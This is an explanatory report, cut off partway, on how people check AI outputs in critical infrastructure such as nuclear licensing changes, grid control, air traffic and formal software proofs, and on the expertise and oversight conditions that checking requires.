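# Human verification of AI outputs in critical infrastructure and the expertise it requires

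## What does it mean for a person to check AI output in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life or essential services: power, water, transport, health care and the digital networks they depend on. The organisations that run these systems increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, write code, propose designs and recommend actions. In most such uses, a qualified person must check the output before anyone relies on it, which engineers call verification. The reviewer, who may be an operator, an engineer or a regulator's specialist, compares the output with the requirements it must meet and the evidence behind it.

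How carefully a person needs to check an output depends on how it will be used. A system is safety-relevant if its failure or wrong action could injure people or remove a protection against injury. The pumps that cool a reactor are safety-relevant, unlike the software that orders the plant's office supplies. An AI tool that produces only text can still affect safety if an operator will follow that text when working on the pumps.

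### From draft to approval

Suppose an engineer at a US nuclear plant wants to change the procedure for testing the turbine's steam valves, and an AI tool drafts the paperwork. A procedure is the approved list of steps that operators follow, so a mistake in it can lead them to operate a valve incorrectly.

The plant must first determine whether it needs permission for the change from the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules lets a plant make many changes without prior approval. But the plant must get a licence amendment before making the change if it alters the technical specifications (the operating limits written into the licence) or meets any of the rule's other criteria.

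Engineers decide in up to three stages whether the NRC must approve a change. In the applicability determination, they check whether section 50.59 governs the change. In the screening, they check whether it needs a full evaluation, and in the evaluation, they decide whether it needs NRC approval. Fox, in *Automating 50.59s with AI*, gives a ratio of roughly 100 determinations to 10 screenings to 1 evaluation.

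Fox, who runs Nuclearn, a company that sells AI for this kind of work, showed how a draft can go wrong. The test used Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, and a plant record about a turbine valve test that staff had not carried out on schedule. The model was asked for a screening and produced four well-worded questions. The industry's guidance has two, by Fox's count, and the model had confused the screening with the stage before it. The example comes from a competitor of general-purpose models, and newer models may not make the same mistake. It still shows why checking takes knowledge, because the draft read like a competent screening, and a reviewer who did not know the guidance or look at it would have had no reason to question the draft.

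Nuclearn's own product splits the work into small pieces and makes more than 80 calls to a language model for the applicability determination alone. Fox considers determinations and screenings ready for use today. The slide gives "Maybe" as the answer to whether an AI-written evaluation is rigorous enough.

The plant engineer checks the draft against the licence, the safety analysis and the guidance, corrects it and signs it. Fox lists the stages of review that such work normally goes through when a person writes it: a self-check by the author, a peer check by a colleague, an independent technical verification and a management review. The plant then issues the new procedure as a controlled document, so the approved version has to reach the place where people do the work.

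These reviewers all need to see what has changed, which is harder with a digital procedure than with a paper one. *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, by Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, describes the conversion of three paper procedures into digital ones for a reactor test facility at Idaho National Laboratory. The software selects the next step based on what the operator enters, so someone can change that branching, or the input a step requires, and leave the displayed words almost unchanged. The team concluded that reviewers need a fixed, readable record that shows changes to the logic as well as the text. Their project involved no AI drafting and did not measure how well reviewers performed. But such a record is needed more when an AI tool can rewrite both the words and the branching, because the engineer who signs may not have made the change and so cannot rely on remembering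 it.

### What a check can and cannot establish

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. To verify the revised valve procedure, a reviewer confirms that it meets its stated requirement, such as a test every three months with a set limit on how long the valve may take to close. To validate it, someone has to judge whether that requirement is right, for example whether a test every three months would find a sticking valve soon enough. An AI draft can meet the requirement and still be a bad idea. Validation also depends more on knowledge that nobody has written down. Fox cites the need for outside context and "tribal knowledge" as one reason full evaluations remain difficult for AI.

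Two numbers describe how well a reviewer separates good outputs from bad. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. If 20 of 1,000 AI drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 15 of them has a detection rate of 75%. If the same reviewer also flags 49 of the 980 correct drafts, the false-alarm rate is only 5%, but more than three-quarters of the 64 drafts sent back are correct, and 5 wrong drafts still go through.

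Neither number is very informative alone, because a reviewer can avoid every false alarm by approving everything or catch every error by rejecting everything. The example also shows why good AI can be tiring to check, because a larger share of flags are false alarms when errors are rarer.

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. The share of errors that gets past both is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first missed. If each reviewer misses 25% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, about 6% (0.25 × 0.25) get past both, or roughly one of the 20 wrong drafts. If both trust the same faulty source, the second may miss everything the first missed, and five wrong drafts still get through. Engineers call a mistake shared by producer and checker a common-mode error.

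The NRC's quality rules for nuclear plants, *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, require people other than the original designers to verify a design, though they may belong to the same organisation. They can review the design, calculate the result another way or run tests. The requirement predates AI assistants, and the designer and verifier could satisfy it even if both took their understanding of the plant from the same AI summary.

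### How much time the reviewer has

A person checking documents, code or designs has days to months to do it. The reviewer can look up sources, repeat a calculation, ask a colleague or send the draft back. Reviewing an application to raise a reactor's power output takes time near the long end of that range. According to Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, the NRC aims to finish such a review, which covers about 120 technical areas, in under twelve months.

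Operators usually have seconds or minutes to check an AI recommendation. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), which drew on work with grid, rail and air traffic organisations in Europe, explains how this limit arises on a power grid. Each possible action has a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 12 minutes to work. The operator has 8 minutes to decide, and if the AI takes 3 minutes to produce its recommendation, 5 remain to check it. That may be enough time to simulate the proposal, as grid engineers already do with their own ideas, but not to redo the analysis.

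Railways and air traffic control have similar time limits, though some decisions allow more time. Mussi and colleagues report that a rail accident calls for decisions within minutes, while a temporary obstruction may allow a few hours. Air traffic supervisors can plan an hour or two ahead for a military exercise but have minutes when a controller falls ill.

When a system acts by itself, a person has no time to check each action beforehand. Instead, engineers examine the system before they put it into service, and someone monitors it afterwards.

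With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Mussi and colleagues give examples of both from a proposed AI tool that would divide airspace into sectors for controllers. Under "management by consent", the tool carries out a new sector plan only after a supervisor agrees. Under full automation, it puts the plan into effect and the supervisor can only revise it later, which is a weaker form of on-the-loop oversight than being able to intervene as the system acts. The researchers consider it an open question how far humans can oversee such systems in practice. The two terms describe the person's role but don't establish whether the checking is effective, since a person in the loop can still approve every error.

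### Who does the checking

In a control room, the operator on shift decides whether to act on an AI recommendation. Mussi and colleagues found that many parties take part in an air traffic decision, including airlines, airports and maintenance teams, but one supervisor or controller typically makes the final decision. That person has to check the recommendation alone and under time pressure.

The responsible engineer has more time. This engineer owns a design or document and signs for its content, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. The independent checker is another engineer who knows enough to have done the work but took no part in it. In the valve case, these two do most of the checking because most changes under section 50.59 never go to the regulator for approval.

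When a change does need approval, the plant's case goes to the regulator's reviewers, who now have AI tools of their own. Nakanishi, a branch chief at the NRC, describes assistants that compare an application with earlier ones, check it against questions the staff asked in the past and pull out the relevant parts of a plant's licence. The agency holds that the assistant must remain an aid with a human in the loop. A reviewer may therefore have to judge both the applicant's AI-generated draft and the assistant's summary of it.

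The most important reactor cases also go to a standing committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In November, the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Two months earlier, the agency had proposed a wider overhaul of its reactor regulations that would also cover existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The division of labour described here may therefore change.

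### Where AI is in use in late 2026

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* traces several decades of research on machine learning for monitoring equipment and diagnosing faults, and describes moving from research to operational use as difficult. But the nuclear industry has put language models into operational use quickly, mostly for paperwork.

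The largest rollout so far is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon offered to the whole US nuclear fleet in August 2026. Atomic Canyon built it with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). According to World Nuclear News, in *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA's Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and its Operating Experience Assistant finds records of relevant past events at plants. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the users in a six-month pilot before the launch. Part of the motive is a shortage of engineers. Atomic Canyon's founder told Axios, for *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, that the planned expansion of nuclear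 power could not happen without generative AI.

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) answers questions and does not control anything. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI tools during the year and most accepted. According to the same report, NIVA and Nuclearn's models "report to humans" and are not involved in plant operations. Whoever asks the question has to check the answer. When EPRI's Austin (2026) presented *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* to the NRC in March, a note on the first slide marked every screenshot as "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT".

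Each answer cites the records behind it, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so an engineer can check whether a record supports a sentence. Citations don't help the engineer notice a relevant record that the search missed. For operating experience, a missed record may be a worse error than an unsupported sentence, because the engineer wants to know whether something similar has happened before. The launch coverage in World Nuclear News and Nuclear Engineering International doesn't include figures on how often either error occurs.

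A third assistant, for troubleshooting, was still in development at the launch, with a pilot planned for later in 2026. It would suggest possible causes of an equipment fault and take staff through the diagnosis step by step, again with citations for them to check before they touch the equipment. This would bring NIVA closer to recommending actions, and staff would often be using it during a fault, when they have less time to read the sources.

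Employees of the nuclear plant operator Southern Nuclear have also developed their own AI applications. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, reports thousands of documented uses of them, and many of these uses are in maintenance planning. The US Department of Energy is trying AI on safety documents for licensing. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), it wants a dedicated tool for recording and resolving discrepancies in those documents.

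Most examples of AI that advises operators directly, or acts for them, come from test sites. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that a system at Argonne National Laboratory diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the fault to operators, and that its engineers took this as evidence that it can be trusted in complex systems. One sensor in a test loop is weak evidence for that. Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (September 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in an experiment, which was a first in the United States. Idaho National Laboratory is working with the chip maker NVIDIA towards a reactor that AI would run autonomously, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026).

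In September 2025, Mussi and colleagues found more plans for AI than working systems in power grids, railways and air traffic control. Grid engineers had simulators but few automated assistants, and the industry proposed an AI that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines. Railway operators were exploring two designs for rescheduling trains after a disruption. In one, dispatchers and an AI assistant propose and test solutions together. In the other, the AI reschedules trains by itself while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. Air traffic supervisors still divided the airspace into sectors without any integrated decision aid.

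### Why so much of the evidence comes from medicine and software

To measure a detection rate, researchers need many outputs of the same kind and a reliable way to learn which were wrong, and both are scarce in infrastructure. On Fox's proportions, the evaluation that demands the most expertise is the one engineers do least often. Grid emergencies are rare and differ from one another. An error in a procedure may have no effect for years, until an operator needs that step.

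Reviewers' accuracy is easier to measure in medicine and software than in critical infrastructure. A radiologist reads thousands of similar images, and biopsies or later scans show which readings were mistaken. Researchers can collect large amounts of code, run it, and plant known mistakes in real work, called seeded errors, to see whether reviewers find them.

The percentages from such studies do not transfer directly to a power plant, because they depend on how common errors are, how long the reviewer has and what the reviewer knows. Patterns of behaviour are more likely to carry over. If doctors accept an AI's wrong answer more readily when they are short of time, control-room operators probably do too. Code review is a closer match for document work, since the reviewer reads long technical text for logical errors. However, an engineer cannot test a safety analysis by staging a reactor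 accident, the way a programmer can test code by running it.

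## Can the checking be left to machines?

An automated checker is any tool that checks outputs without a person, such as a test suite, a physics simulation, a proof checker or a second AI. Expert time is scarce and expensive, so organisations have good reason to give automated checkers all the checking they can do well.

### The case for yes

The best evidence that a machine can completely take over a hard check comes from formal verification of software. Someone writes a specification of exactly what a program must do, then proves mathematically that the program does it. The proof covers every input the specification describes, not just the ones someone tested. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof is valid.

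Until recently, formal verification took so much work that it was limited to a few systems. One of them is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, for only 8,700 lines of program code.

With AI, such proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see if it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property to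 prove for 239 of these tests was that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The comparison with seL4 is not quite fair, because the seL4 proofs show that the kernel meets its specification, and ruling out crashes is a smaller task. But a few weeks for 123 libraries is still a very large reduction in effort.

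Nobody could read all of these AI-written proofs. Smith (2026) gives their length as 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, and Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that nobody would need to read such proofs. If an AI invents a step, the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. The proof checker is small, and people have verified it separately, so a reviewer can rely on the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

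Two projects have since extended the method to other kinds of processor. The Anthropic proofs describe programs running on RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the more widely used x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that a team had built with AI models and expert guidance. It covers a complete x86 program as it runs under Linux. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of security properties for the unmodified code that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

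Physical equipment has no exact equivalent of a proof checker, but a simulation with hard limits comes close. If an AI recommends sending power around an overloaded line, a simulation calculates the resulting flow on every other line, and a simple rule blocks the action if any flow exceeds that line's rating. The AI can propose any action because it doesn't control whether the action goes ahead.

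*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI models propose actions, a rules engine checks each important one against fixed limits, and a physics model validated by engineers makes the final decision. In one test, the system set up airflow simulations for 100 aircraft shapes it had not seen before. The share that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. The researchers work for the company that makes the system, and they describe several parts of its reactor control as still research targets.

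Some officials expect machines to take over most of the work of running a plant. At a symposium in Vienna in December 2025, Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, presented a slide estimating less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations" at future AI-controlled plants, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. He described software that would compare a live plant with a digital copy, detect small deviations early and recommend action.

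Grosvenor and colleagues report that the NRC also anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed Part 57, a 2026 rule for very small reactors. This falls well short of approving an AI to run a reactor, and conventional control software can also operate one autonomously. The same researchers report that the NRC, in its 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules for AI, expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

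### A proof covers only what someone wrote down

A proof checker can't check whether the specification itself is right. Suppose a specification requires a controller to open a relief valve whenever pressure exceeds a limit, but its author forgot to require the valve to close again. The proof checker would accept a controller that opened the valve and left it open until the system had drained. An engineer who knows the plant would probably notice the omission, but only by reading the specification.

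This limit applies to the Anthropic proofs. As EconoTimes notes, they cover the chosen entry points under the modelled conditions and don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library could return a wrong number every time without crashing. The seL4 proofs have conditions too. In August 2026, Proofcraft, the company that maintains them, completed the proof that the kernel keeps information confidential on a common type of processor, subject to a published list of assumptions (Proofcraft, 2026).

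"Verified" can also mean very little if nobody checks what the proof covers. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method in which an AI writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately stated requirement, and 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be. The researchers caution that a proof without such a tie isn't necessarily empty, since a program can state a meaningful requirement in its own code. They also blame how the results are reported rather than the method, which was never meant to prove more. A manager who saw only the 99.1% figure would still badly misjudge what had been proved.

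Vempaty and colleagues also give an example of a specification that is too weak. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the answer to be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 passes, even when the list is 5, 3, 7.

Experts therefore still have work to do, but much less to read. In the Signal project, about 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents wrote the proofs on their own. At 200 lines an hour, one expert could read the trusted lines once in about 130 hours.

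In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) draw the same conclusion from their work at a verification company. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. AI can help with this too. In one case they describe, an AI model translated a program into formal language and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to tell whether the code is correct.

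A power plant or a railway is harder to describe accurately than software, which runs on processors that follow a published design. Pumps wear out, sensors drift, and a maintenance team may have fitted a part that differs from the drawing. Even with perfect limits, a simulation can approve a dangerous action if it models a closed valve as open.

### A second AI may make the same mistake

Many checks, such as whether a safety argument has left out a hazard, have no specification precise enough for a proof. For these, the obvious automated checker is a second AI. It is cheap, doesn't get bored, and will catch many of the first AI's errors. But like a second human reviewer, it can't catch errors it shares with the first (common-mode errors), so its value depends on how often those occur.

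Vempaty and colleagues tested their own, stricter system, in which the same model (Claude Opus 4.7) wrote both the specification and the program, and every proof had to refer to the separate specification. Even so, 11% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another failed tests that the AI had not seen. If the model misunderstood the task, it could make the same mistake in both the specification and the program, and the proof checker would find that they agreed. The researchers don't claim that this explains every failure, since a failed test doesn't show where the mistake began.

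Asking the same AI again helps less than one might expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, the five averaged 86% and the best reached 92%.

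If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only about 61% of the groups (0.97^16). The actual figure was 86%, so the errors must have been concentrated in a minority of the groups. The models were therefore more dependable on most questions, but a model that got a question wrong once was much more likely than usual to get it wrong again. So a plant that asks a model to check its own answer will catch fewer errors than the single-try accuracy suggests.

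Disagreement between repeated answers is still a useful warning. Each of the five models gave at least one correct answer in every group, so repeated tries would often expose a problem by producing different answers, and a reviewer could look at those cases first. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can be wrong the same way every time.

Two details limit how far these results apply to infrastructure. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't estimate an error rate on plant documents. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than with text. The models are therefore weaker at the skills needed to read a gauge, chart or wiring diagram than at those needed to read a procedure.

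The results don't show that people are more reliable either. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on a single try. The researchers had also removed the questions people most often got wrong, which should have raised the human score.

An AI's stated confidence does not solve the problem. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a model judging its own work has all the blind spots it had when producing it, and can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never encountered. They recommend a checker that works differently, such as a physics model to check a language model. A model from another developer may also help, but the two may still share mistakes because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

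The grading of Humanity's First Exam made good use of a second AI but left a gap that is easy to overlook. One AI graded the answers against an answer key, and a model from another company reviewed the ones marked wrong. The second model rated about 3% of them as possibly acceptable. This audit could find correct answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers that the first AI had accepted. A plant that sends only flagged documents to a second reviewer has the same gap and also lacks an answer key.

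### Testing can't reach the rarest failures

Suppose an automated checker has handled 1,000 cases without a mistake. Its failure rate could be zero, or it could have been lucky. Statisticians set an upper limit on the failure rate by calculating how high it could be before 1,000 cases without a mistake became implausible.

If a checker fails on a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 1,000 cases without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases.

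An organisation can test an automated checker on 30,000 cases if the checker reads documents and somebody knows the right answers. But some systems have much stricter targets. Aviation engineers, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for 1,000 copies running side by side.

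Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They concluded that it also holds when engineers run several versions of a program and compare the results, because testing cannot establish that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini gave a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system which has run for a certain time without failure has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it.

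The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those the checker will handle in use, which is the harder condition to meet for infrastructure. Suppose severe storms account for 1 in 1,000 grid decisions. A representative sample of 30,000 decisions would contain about 30 from storms. Even if the checker handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate during storms would be 3/30, or about 10%. The overall figure of 1 in 10,000 would still be correct, but it would be very little evidence of the checker's reliability during storms, when good decisions matter most.

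Engineers should create more rare cases in a simulator, but they can only simulate conditions they have thought of, and for some of those nobody knows the right response. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the NRC's 2024 assessment lists both problems, rare inputs and the lack of a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. Updates make things worse. A new version of an AI model may behave differently, so the old version's clean record doesn't simply carry over.

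Bahran's 5% has the same weakness, since it covers only normal operations, where records are plentiful and a machine is easiest to test. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, told 404 Media she worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident and that people could lose the knowledge they need to respond.

The same arithmetic applies to human checkers, so it does not by itself favour them. To show that an engineer misses fewer than 1 error in 10,000, an organisation would have to give that engineer 30,000 faulty drafts, and the engineer would have to catch every fault. This would take nearly 14 years at ten drafts every working day, whereas a machine could do it in days. So for moderate error rates, an organisation can know an automated checker's performance much better than it will ever know an engineer's.

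An expert may make different mistakes from the machine, and may recognise that a situation is unlike anything in the tests. These are better reasons for keeping an expert than a record of near-perfect checking, which nobody can prove. Formal proofs avoid the statistical limit because they cover all inputs at once. But a proof depends on its model of the world, which often omits the same rare conditions that the tests missed.

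### Someone has to answer for the decision

An engineer's signature on a design shows who must explain it if something goes wrong. An AI can't lose a licence or answer questions under oath. Regulators have kept this responsibility with people even where they have accepted AI. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of an airspace management system that the US Federal Aviation Administration put into service in September 2026. Under this system, air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

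Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to Bahran's slide on similar grounds. She told 404 Media that AI-generated safety analysis, combined with so little human intervention, was a concerted move away from humans in the loop, and that other safety-critical uses of AI typically emphasise meaningful human control. Reactors do already have automatic protection systems that shut them down, without waiting for a person, when a measurement crosses a limit. Those systems are simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly in advance, and named people approved the analysis. Approving a large AI model in the same way would be much harder.

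Making someone responsible does not in itself catch errors. If the person who signs can't tell a good safety case from a bad one, the signature only determines who is blamed. The signer must know enough to ask what the automated checkers covered and to refuse to sign, but doesn't need to repeat every calculation.

### Which checks still need an expert?

A single document may need several kinds of check. For the revised turbine valve procedure, a machine can confirm that every step number and unit is correct, and a second AI can look for steps that contradict each other, but an engineer still has to validate the test itself.

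| Check | Who can do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are the arithmetic, units and cross-references right? | Machine | Fixed rules settle each case |
| Does the proof establish the specification? | Machine | A proof checker is more dependable than a human reader |
| Does an action stay within set limits? | Machine, where engineers have validated the simulation | The result depends on correct plant data |
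| Does a cited source support the sentence? | Shared | AI can check every sentence while a person checks a sample |
| Does code or a procedure contain a logical error? | Shared | AI finds many errors but may share the author's misunderstanding |
| Has the analysis left out a hazard? | Shared, with an expert deciding | AI can suggest additions, but no answer key exists |
| Do the specification, limits and model match the real plant? | Expert | The answer may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down |
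| Is this situation unlike the ones in the tests? | Expert, with automatic warnings | A model can be confidently wrong about new conditions |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Expert with legal responsibility | Someone must answer for the decision |

More of these checks will probably move to machines as AI improves. AI is getting better at drafting specifications and finding gaps in them, so experts may spend less time writing them and more time approving them. Better models will also make fewer mistakes for a second AI to miss. Both models could still make some of the same mistakes, so an organisation would need to measure how often this happens before relying on one to check the other.

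The statistical limit will not weaken in the same way, because a better checker has a lower failure rate, and a lower rate takes more trials to demonstrate. AI can help by generating unusual test cases and by extending proofs to more software, but the tests and the models behind the proofs may still omit the condition that eventually causes a failure.

The need for a responsible person doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Lawmakers could change who is responsible, for instance by making the operating company liable for whatever its automated checkers approve. The company would then need people who understood the plant well enough to help it decide how much to trust those checkers.

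## What must a reviewer know and be able to do?

The checks that still need an expert require several kinds of knowledge, and one person rarely has them all. A reviewer must understand how the physical system behaves, how this particular plant or network differs from others, what each requirement is for, how the AI tool tends to fail, and what is happening now. The reviewer also needs the opportunity to use that knowledge.

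### The parts of checking expertise

A reviewer needs to know how the physical system behaves. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents designed an ammonia plant. Changing the plant's capacity raised no errors, even though the equipment was still sized for the old capacity. A chemical engineer would expect higher output to need larger pipes and compressors, and would be suspicious if their sizes stayed the same. The plant's energy figures also looked good until someone checked which parts of the process they included.

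A reviewer needs to know which pump the plant has as well as how pumps work in general. When engineers replace a pump, they have to update the piping diagram, hydraulic calculation, layout, instrument list and control logic by hand, according to *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026). An AI agent can draft a new piping diagram quickly but can't tell whether it agrees with the simulation or the layout, so the reviewer has to repeat the cross-checks to find out. A reviewer who remembers the replacement at least knows which documents to compare first. Lacking this kind of knowledge can be disastrous. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on AI and software engineering, gives the example of Chernobyl, where nobody had properly explained important details of the reactor's design to its operators.

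Reviewers most need to understand a requirement's purpose when an output technically meets it. Trainee air traffic controllers in the UK learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had two programs control simulated traffic in exercises from the trainees' course. One program, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes. Instructors watched three half-hour runs by each. Both programs kept aircraft at least the minimum distance apart, but the assessor graded both unsatisfactory for safety.

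Controllers must issue instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late, the wind changes or no further instruction follows. Hawk's assessor noted six occasions when Hawk had not done this. After revisions, Hawk earned satisfactory grades for planning, coordination and controlling technique in August 2025 but failed on safety again. An automated checker that measured only the distance between aircraft would have passed both programs.

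Reviewers also need to know the tool's typical mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool for keeping aircraft apart may resolve one conflict but create another, or may lack information that the controller has. A controller who knows this will check the surrounding traffic before accepting a new route, even if the route clearly solves the original problem.

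Finally, an output can be right for a situation that no longer exists. Suppose an AI tool recommends sending power over a line that a maintenance crew is about to disconnect, and nobody has entered the work in the system. The operator who took the crew's phone call can reject the recommendation at once, but an equally experienced engineer in another building wouldn't know about the work.

### Judgement that nobody has written down

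Some of this expertise is tacit knowledge, which *tl;dr* defines as undocumented knowledge in someone's head. An organisation loses it when the people who have it leave.

Suppose, for example, that an AI tool proposes a layout for the pipes around a heat exchanger. Every pipe connects the right equipment, no two pipes collide, and the total length is short. But an experienced piping engineer sees that a fitter could not reach the shut-off valve without scaffolding, and that one pipe blocks the space needed to pull out the exchanger's tubes for cleaning. Neither problem would affect the plant until it needed maintenance. The engineer may sense that the layout is bad before working out why, because they have watched crews struggle with similar ones.

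*Literature Survey on Automatic Pipe Routing* (Blokland, van der Mei and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers often still design piping by hand because it is so complex. Engineers can turn part of their judgement into rules, such as a minimum clearance in front of every valve, and software can then apply those rules to thousands of valves. But in the ammonia project, no rule covered one wrong design value, and none of the findings identified it. Tacit knowledge is therefore most useful for faults that nobody has yet thought to write a rule about, and people acquire it mostly by working on real plants.

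### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer can know all of this and still fail to stop a bad output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight requires a person to have access to the relevant facts ("epistemic access"), the power to intervene ("causal power"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The paper does not list competence as a condition because it treats competence as something that helps a person meet these four. How fully the person must meet them depends on the situation.

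A fully qualified operator still lacks access to the facts if the screen shows the AI's recommendation without the sensor readings behind it. Time pressure can have the same effect, since an operator who has five seconds to look at the readings can make little use of them.

An operator may see that a recommendation is wrong but be unable to stop it from being carried out. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a stop button that doesn't work, and for objecting in a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default. An override available for only a fraction of a second is hardly better.

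Self-control means the reviewer can choose an action and carry it through, which an exhausted engineer at the end of a night shift may be unable to do. It also includes staying focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The employer should redesign such a job, because a more disciplined person would probably fail too.

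A reviewer can have unsuitable intentions without malice. An engineer who checks a design and also has to deliver the project on time has a reason to overlook a doubtful result. An operator who has to write a report after every override, but not after an approval, also has a reason to approve outputs they doubt.

Sterz and colleagues, who work in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, derived the conditions by asking what a person needs to reduce a system's risks. They did not measure how many errors people catch when the conditions hold. On their account, someone who lacks access, power or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome, even if signing off makes that person legally responsible.

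A drone experiment gives some support to the link between power and responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than people who had a choice. These findings are about feelings, so they don't show that a meaningful choice would have led to fewer crashes.

### Who oversees what in air traffic control

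Few organisations could find one person with all the necessary knowledge and authority, so most have to divide the work. Gaube and colleagues describe a possible division in air traffic control, where AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends new flight paths.

| Who | What they oversee | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
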